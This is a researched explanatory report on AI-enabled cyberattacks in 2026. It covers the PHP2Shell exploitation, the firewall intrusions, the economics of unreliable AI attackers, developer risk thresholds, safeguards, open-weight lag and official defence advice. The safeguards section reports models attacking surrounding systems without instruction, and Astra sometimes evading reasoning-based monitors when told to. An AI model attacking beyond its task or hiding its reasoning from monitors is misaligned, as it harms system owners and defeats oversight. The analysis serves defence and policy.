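In October 2026, the programmers who maintain PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's report *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Many people feared that criminals would use AI to attack millions of websites before their owners could install the fixes.

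The discovery was less impressive for AI than it first seemed. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers already knew about the bug. But a known bug left unfixed for two years can become urgent once somebody shows how serious it is.

Attempts to use the flaws began almost immediately. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of them (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed, but Japanese banks had still gone offline.

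By 26 October, one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes attacks that succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, whose setup made success easier. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the industry had spent the week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell". Knott firmly denied that anyone could yet exploit the flaws reliably and indiscriminately.

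Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that attackers had used the PHP2Shell flaws to enter a European government agency and had reached password data within two hours. The format of their commands suggested that an AI agent was reading the results. Unit 42 then withdrew the link to PHP2Shell because it could not confirm how the attackers got in, as The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) notes in an update. The correction does not affect the evidence of AI use, but that evidence was indirect, since a human could have written a script that formatted its output in the same way.

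More convincing reports appeared at the end of October. The security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another company, Dream, had found a campaign against firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network, and suspected a Chinese group. The attackers narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 in four countries, then took over 24 of them (25 in another account), about one in ten of the final list and roughly one in 800 of the original.

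On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attackers only left themselves a way to return. They concentrated on systems linked to the US government, where they stole login details and copied a directory of users. At least one firewall crashed and never came back online.

The evidence for AI involvement comes from what the attackers left behind. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that Dream found Claude Code installed on the attackers' systems, along with a hacking tool configured to use two Chinese models. Nearly 40 scripts also had the consistent structure and comments typical of AI-written code. AI therefore likely helped with the programming, but this evidence doesn't show whether an agent ran the attacks or who decided to concentrate on the government systems.

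Websites fared better than firewalls. Arghire reported on 30 October 2026, in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, that more than 22.6 million exposed systems might be vulnerable but that attackers had not compromised any sites running WordPress, the popular publishing software. One likely reason is that firewalls of the same model and version are nearly identical, so an exploit tailored to one will often work on others, whereas websites run on many combinations of software and settings.

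The flaws stayed in the news after October. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a related flaw had reopened the same route of attack. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, a question that would be unlikely if there had been a wave of successful attacks.

The episode shows that finding a serious flaw leaves most of an attack still to do, even when thousands of people with access to AI are trying to finish the job. It doesn't show that AI can't turn a known flaw into a mass attack. The security company Trail of Bits said it had built a reliable exploit, which it kept private, and defenders acted unusually fast. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, and several large organisations limited access to their websites while they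 worked. The flaws might have caused far more damage if the warnings had been quieter.

### How the work was divided

The cases differ in how much people did, and also in how well anybody can tell:

| Case | AI's part | People's part | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | 80–90% of the tactical work | Built the scaffold, chose targets, approved key steps | Developer's records |
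| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The whole intrusion | Set the test that gave the models their aim | Log of the attacker's actions and developer's confirmation |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Work at every stage, including rebuilding detected software | Chose targets, directed some intrusions, revised instructions | Developer's records |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Nearly all of one large theft | Chose victims and made threats | Developer's records |
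| Firewall attacks, October 2026 | Probably some of the programming | Unknown | Files and logs from the attackers' systems |

In the espionage and extortion cases, people chose the target and decided what to do with whatever the AI obtained. Models are weaker at these judgment tasks, but that doesn't necessarily mean people stayed involved because the AI couldn't manage without them.

That conclusion goes too far. A spy agency would want to approve a break-in at a foreign ministry even if its agents never made mistakes, because the consequences are political. Criminals have similar reasons to control the ransom demand. The false findings in the 2025 campaign are evidence that people had to check the work, but the model that produced them is now more than a year old. At Hugging Face, the agent moved through several internal clusters without human approval at any point.

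The agent in the Hugging Face attack also didn't need to do some of the work that criminals and spies do, such as selling data, negotiating with a victim or keeping its access secret for months. Its success shows that AI can handle the technical steps in the middle of a real attack without help, but not how well it would handle the rest.

The skills an attacker still had to supply are a more useful measure of the human contribution than the time they spent. If a person spends five minutes choosing a target and an agent spends ten hours breaking in, the person has contributed less than 1% of the time but determined the attack's whole purpose. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for misuse in cyber operations and concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out for how well they organise AI agents and tools, and no longer for their technical skill. This fits the espionage campaigns,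 in which people put much of their effort into the software and instructions that controlled the agents.

### Attacks that never enter the record

All of these cases became public because someone detected the attack and chose to publish. Intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep successful operations secret, and a victim may never notice a well-executed intrusion. If AI has made some attackers harder to detect, their attacks are the most likely to be missing from the public record. That record probably overrepresents careless operators, such as the one who exposed a server address.

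AI companies see only part of how attackers use AI. Anthropic can study requests to Claude, but not an attacker's use of another company's models or of an open model running on the attacker's own computers. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) points out that the 832 accounts are only the banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. An attacker who used Claude for one small task and did the rest elsewhere would be less likely to appear among them.

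Other biases exaggerate AI's role. Security companies gain attention by reporting AI-driven attacks, and researchers who expect to find an agent may attribute tidy scripts to one. They can just as easily mistake an agent's work for a human's, because a capable agent can use the same tools and leave similar traces.

Even a victim with excellent records may not know what attacked it. When Hugging Face first disclosed its intrusion, it had recorded more than 17,000 events and knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent used. OpenAI then identified the models as its own. A criminal would have had no reason to come forward, and the clearest case of an unaided AI attack might have remained unsolved.

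## When an uneven attacker becomes practical

Whether an AI-driven attack is practical depends on what the attacker wants. A spy agency may need to get into one particular ministry. A criminal who will rob anyone can put up with many failures, as long as each attempt costs little and nobody traces it. A model that often fails can therefore be useful to the criminal before it is useful to the agency.

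### Possible, reliable or cheap

A "practical" attack can mean one that has worked once, one that works reliably without human help, or one that costs less than a human team. OpenAI's models met the first standard in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Two later models met the second on Zero Energy, but that was one simulated network with no security team.

Low cost doesn't require reliability. If each attempt costs $c$ in model fees and $h$ in human time, and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is

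$$\frac{c+h}{p}$$

The AI Security Institute estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. A model that cost $100 per attempt and needed no supervision would match that cost if it succeeded only 5% of the time. If a specialist also had to spend two hours on each attempt, the model would have to succeed 15% of the time.

This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because it assumes that failed attempts have no consequences beyond the fees. It also leaves out the work of building a scaffold and getting a capable model without safeguards. Still, fees are now so low that they are unlikely to stop anyone. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news report for IT staff, draws the same conclusion from the typical cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to take over Zero Energy.

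### One weak stage

Suppose an attack has five stages, and a model gets through them 99%, 99%, 95%, 95% and 10% of the time. If the stages are independent and every one must succeed, the chance of completing the attack is

$$0.99\times0.99\times0.95\times0.95\times0.1\approx0.09$$

The 10% stage accounts for nearly all of the failures, so improving the others achieves very little:

| | Average success per stage | Chance of a complete attack |
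|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 9% |
| The four strong stages become perfect | 82% | 10% |
| The weak stage rises to 90% | 96% | 80% |
| A person does the weak stage and never fails | 98% | 88% |

This is one reason progress can look sudden. When the weak stage improved, a benchmark that averaged the five stages would rise from 80% to 96%, while the number of completed attacks would rise ninefold. Before that, years of improvement in the strong stages would have made almost no difference to that number. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it every time. Improvement in one weak stage could produce a jump like this, but the results don't show whether a single stage was responsible.

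A person who does the work the model does badly has the same effect as a better model, and needs to be good only at that work. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign handled the planning and record-keeping that agents of that period did badly. An attacker can also choose a victim that can be attacked without the skill the model lacks. If the model is poor at hiding, for example, an organisation that doesn't monitor its network is a better target.

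The same arithmetic helps defenders, since a defence that cuts the chance of success at any one stage to 10% limits the whole attack to at most a 10% chance. But this works only if the attacker has no way around that defence. If a network offers five independent routes past the difficult stage, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 41%.

### The stages that cost attackers most

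Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger from frontier models is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that have always been expensive. For example, finding an unknown flaw can take specialists months, and that expense has largely limited advanced attacks to skilled, well-funded groups.

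The effect depends on how the cost of an attack is divided among its steps. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $80,000 is spent on finding a flaw. Cutting the cost of finding the flaw by 90% would save $72,000, while making everything else free would save only $20,000.

Rodriguez and colleagues started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. For each stage of an attack, they asked how much time, effort and knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They then built tests around the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers tend to get stuck. They compare their collection of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, because analysts can reassess the same attacks whenever a new model appears.

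Their test results are now of historical interest. Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited to 30 commands per attempt, solved 12 of 50 challenges but none of the 12 hardest. The researchers concluded that it could not carry out a whole attack or give much help with a serious one.

Their analysis of what to test has held up better. They warned that existing tests neglected evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access). More than a year later, evasion was GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's tests.

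The framework has two weaknesses when applied to an attacker with uneven capabilities. First, it identifies bottlenecks by what is hard for people, but a stage that is easy for people can be hard for a model. For example, a human attacker with some experience can tell which files look valuable, so a list of difficult human skills might leave that judgment out. Second, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest combining the results into a single score, possibly a weighted average. An average can be high even when one stage still blocks the attack, so an estimate for the whole attack would be more informative.

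### Trying again

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts looks unreliable, but an attacker can run it more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx0.97$$

Independence is a strong assumption, since repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks tend to succeed or fail together. If the same is true of networks, a 30% success rate could mean that the model can always break into three networks in ten and never into the other seven. Ten attempts on one network would then still have only a 30% chance of success. But an attacker who makes one attempt on each of ten randomly chosen networks would still have a 97% chance of getting into at least one.

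Repetition therefore helps a criminal who will take any victim much more than a spy who wants a particular one. It also makes smaller victims worth attacking. A thief who can make $500 from a small firm won't spend $2,000 of expert time attacking it. But a model that costs $168 per attempt and succeeds half the time lowers the average cost of a successful attack to $336, which leaves a profit.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026) expects this shift to do the most harm to small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Their defences are often weak, and skilled attackers may not have found them worth the effort before. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

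### When a failure raises the alarm

Retrying is less useful if a failed attempt can end the whole campaign. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and leads to detection that stops the attacker with probability $d$. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again from the same position. The chance of eventual success, $S$, then satisfies

$$S=p+(1-p-d)S$$

because after an uneventful failure the attacker is back where they started. Solving for $S$ gives

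$$S=\frac{p}{p+d}$$

For a model that succeeds on only 5% of attempts ($p=0.05$), the results are:

| Chance of being stopped on each attempt | Eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 83% | 17 |
| 5% | 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 |

A weak attacker nearly always succeeds if nobody is watching, but usually fails against a watchful defender. The odds depend only on the ratio between $p$, the attacker's success rate, and $d$, the defender's chance of stopping each attempt. If a new model doubles $p$ and the defender also doubles $d$, the odds don't change.

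When an attacker works offline, for example by searching a private copy of software for flaws, $d$ is zero and even a low success rate is enough, but every attempt inside someone else's network carries some risk.

In real campaigns, $p$ and $d$ can change. An agent that learns from its failures raises $p$, while defenders who notice something odd raise $d$. A warning stops an attack only if somebody acts on it in time, and at Hugging Face the agent had days to work. Even if one victim removes the attacker, it can move on to the next, unless the first victim's warning arrives before it does.

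### What people expected

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI could not reliably carry out a long attack unaided, which fitted the tests available then. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. The report had described the technology at the time rather than predicted its future, but anyone who planned around that limit had very little time before it changed.

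Official forecasts have mostly been cautious about dates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in an assessment covering the period to 2025, judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving existing methods. A later NCSC assessment, covering the period to 2027, expected AI tools to enable more states and other groups to break into networks. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the NCSC's annual review, judged that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

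These forecasts have held up, partly because they are hard to get wrong. They predict a direction but not an amount, and even the direction is hard to confirm.

Numerical forecasts have been less accurate, and they have underestimated the pace of progress. The AI Security Institute (AISI) shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks, and newer models then exceeded the faster trend too. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI acknowledged that its evidence could not show when AI would reach particular levels of capability.

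Zero Energy surprised the people who built it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes. Thesis9 reports that AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

Meserole told Congress in June that none of this should have been a surprise. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview later reached 93%. AI systems had also been finding previously unknown flaws in real software for nearly two years. One found a flaw in a widely used database in summer 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 flaws with AI in spring 2025, and Google's system had found about 20 by that August.

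Meserole is probably right about the individual skills, but AISI was also right to be surprised by the whole attack, because steady improvement in every stage can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks. The trend in programming scores is a reasonable guide to how well models will program, but a poor one to when they will be able to complete an intrusion. To predict that, forecasters would need to know which stage was weakest and how fast it was improving, and public tests rarely measure either.

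The NCSC has since made one prediction with a deadline. *Cyber chief*, its news release from late 2026, warns in its headline of AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years. Even this prediction will be hard to judge unless people agree on what counts as AI-powered, because some attackers already use AI at every stage of their work.

### Where companies draw the line

AI developers have published policies that set out in advance which capabilities would require stronger protection. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds in its members' policies. Two ideas recur. One is a model that gives people with little expertise substantial help with sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that can carry out a whole attack without people. The details vary a good deal:

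| Company | What a model must be able to do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (one of three thresholds) | Take over a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, automatically and from start to finish |
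| OpenAI ("Critical") | Either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

The same test result can meet one company's threshold but not another's. AISI counts the Zero Energy result as support for OpenAI's rating of the Astra models. But the result probably would not meet Meta's threshold, because Meta gives a fully patched network as an example and Zero Energy was not one.

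The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on how much help is "significant" or what "state of the art" security means. It also notes that the policies focus on unskilled attackers and generally contain little about highly skilled groups. That is a serious omission, because skilled groups are best able to do whatever the model can't.

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet its "Critical" threshold. A model needs to satisfy only one of the threshold's two conditions, and OpenAI's evidence was mainly about finding and exploiting unknown flaws. AISI published its evidence about complete attacks three months later.

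OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", which under its rules requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen those safeguards, judged them sufficient, and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI therefore decided both how dangerous its own model was and whether its safeguards were good enough, although outside testers such as Irregular contributed evidence about the danger.

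### What safeguards change

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its limits. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An 8.5% failure rate would not stop an attacker who could keep trying without penalty. The detection formula applies here too. If 8.5% of attempts got through and each attempt carried a 20% chance of a permanent ban, an attacker would eventually succeed 30% of the time. With no bans, the figure would be 100%. A banned attacker may return under another name, so checks on who is asking, like those OpenAI requires for Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, provide some protection that refusals can't.

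An attacker also needs more than one answer to complete an attack. If an agent works for 15 hours, the safeguards have to keep failing throughout. OpenAI now monitors high-risk users across conversations, which should make it harder to disguise an attack as a series of innocent tasks, as the espionage group did with Claude in 2025.

These measures deal with people who misuse a model, but in the Hugging Face incident nobody had asked the models to attack anyone. Afterward, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and built a test that tempts a model to attack the systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

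That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra has more control than its predecessor over the reasoning it writes down as it works. Much of the company's monitoring depends on reading that reasoning, and when instructed to evade the monitors in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded. Overall, Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol, so the finding is more a warning about future models than evidence of a current failure.

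### How long until anyone can download it

Safeguards of this kind depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and users can then remove the refusals and run it where nobody is monitoring it. The developer also can't withdraw the model once it has been released.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was the strongest open model AISI had tested. It performed about as well as the four-months-older Claude Opus 4.6 on single-skill tasks, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, on simulated networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests,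 but that result is more relevant to a complete attack.

Open models are also cheap. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with either of those Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. But GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 only as far as the 11th of the 32 steps and then stalled, and DeepSeek did worse. Low prices make an open model practical only once it can get past its weakest stage some of the time, because repeated attempts are worth little if they all stop in the same place.

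If the lag stays the same, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC, using a lag of four to six months, also expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027.

These dates are rough. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Developers can also close the gap by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole points out that this can transfer the stronger model's skills without its safeguards.

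### The case for alarm and the case for caution

There is a case for alarm even if AI can't beat a well-run security team, because many organisations have no such team and an attacker can choose among them. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of basic official standards. The price of an attempt is already low, and within months attackers may not need to get past any safeguards. Past numerical forecasts have also tended to predict slower progress than occurred, which is a reason to prepare earlier than current forecasts suggest.

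Speed adds to the problem. Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* reports that the NCSC, when announcing a national defence programme in July 2026, warned that attacks at machine speed could "overwhelm traditional defences". A software warning on Saturday does little good if the intruder needs five hours and the security staff take until Monday to respond.

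According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said in April that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy only partly resolved that question, because it had stronger protections but still no defenders. The NCSC warns that the result does not prove "that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and thinks such attacks would probably be detectable.

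Real events also give some support to caution. The NCSC had not detected any attacks by fully autonomous AI systems when it announced the programme. In October, the feared wave of break-ins through the PHP flaws did not happen. But this evidence is limited, because the publicly available models had safeguards and victims may not recognise an autonomous attack.

The two cases mostly concern different targets. The case for alarm is stronger for an organisation with old software and nobody watching its network, because it resembles the test ranges in the ways that matter most. For an organisation with good defences and staff who respond at any hour, there is still little direct evidence either way. The missing number is $d$, the chance that ordinary defenders would notice and stop an AI intruder. Tests on undefended ranges cannot measure it, however hard the ranges are to break into.

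### How AI helps defenders

Defenders can use the same models to make attacks less likely to succeed and more likely to be detected. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, on joint work with the NCSC, describes using them to strengthen systems in advance, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Finding flaws is the most developed of these uses. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, a British official named Chichester describes government teams "finding vulnerabilities that would have taken weeks or months to find".

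Governments are also trying to use AI on a larger scale. Britain's Cyber Shield programme would find flaws in old systems and coordinate repairs nationally. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes government trials of frontier models in defence.

But defenders also work through a chain of stages, any of which can be weak. They have to find a flaw, write a fix and install it everywhere. If AI made the first two stages each 99% reliable, but organisations installed only 30% of fixes before an attack arrived, they would fix only 29% of the flaws in time. Computers can check whether a fix works, but deciding when a hospital can restart a critical system takes judgment and the cooperation of its staff. Faster discovery could even make matters worse for a while by revealing more flaws than organisations can repair.

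Defenders have some advantages, since they can study their own systems openly and often get access to the strongest models before criminals do. According to a guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, if both sides end up with comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage is likely to shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical systems, and insiders who already have access.

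### The official advice of December 2026

On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations to reconsider their risks. The agency warned that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are now probably out of date, as are decisions to accept a known weakness. KBY Technologies reports three priorities for technical staff.

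The most urgent step is to reduce what outsiders can reach. Organisations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, and put many of the remaining systems behind a login or a private network. For systems that stay exposed, the NCSC wants staff to install security updates within hours rather than days, watch continuously for signs of a break-in, and be able to isolate and restore the system.

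Old systems that face the internet come next. If staff can't scan, update or monitor one, they should plan to replace or remove it, and assume in the meantime that somebody may already have broken in. The remaining advice for the wider network is to strengthen logins, especially for administrators, keep tested backups, rehearse for an attack, and remove unsupported software.

Most of these measures change a quantity in the calculations above. Exposing fewer systems leaves an attacker fewer routes to try, installing updates promptly lowers $p$, and monitoring raises $d$ if somebody responds. Backups don't change any of these quantities, but they reduce the damage when an attack succeeds.

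The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new. Organisations have often put it off because it is expensive and disruptive, and because attackers had limited time to spend on any one victim. KBY Technologies suggests organisations begin by listing every service reachable from the internet, naming an owner for each, and marking any services that nobody could update within a day.
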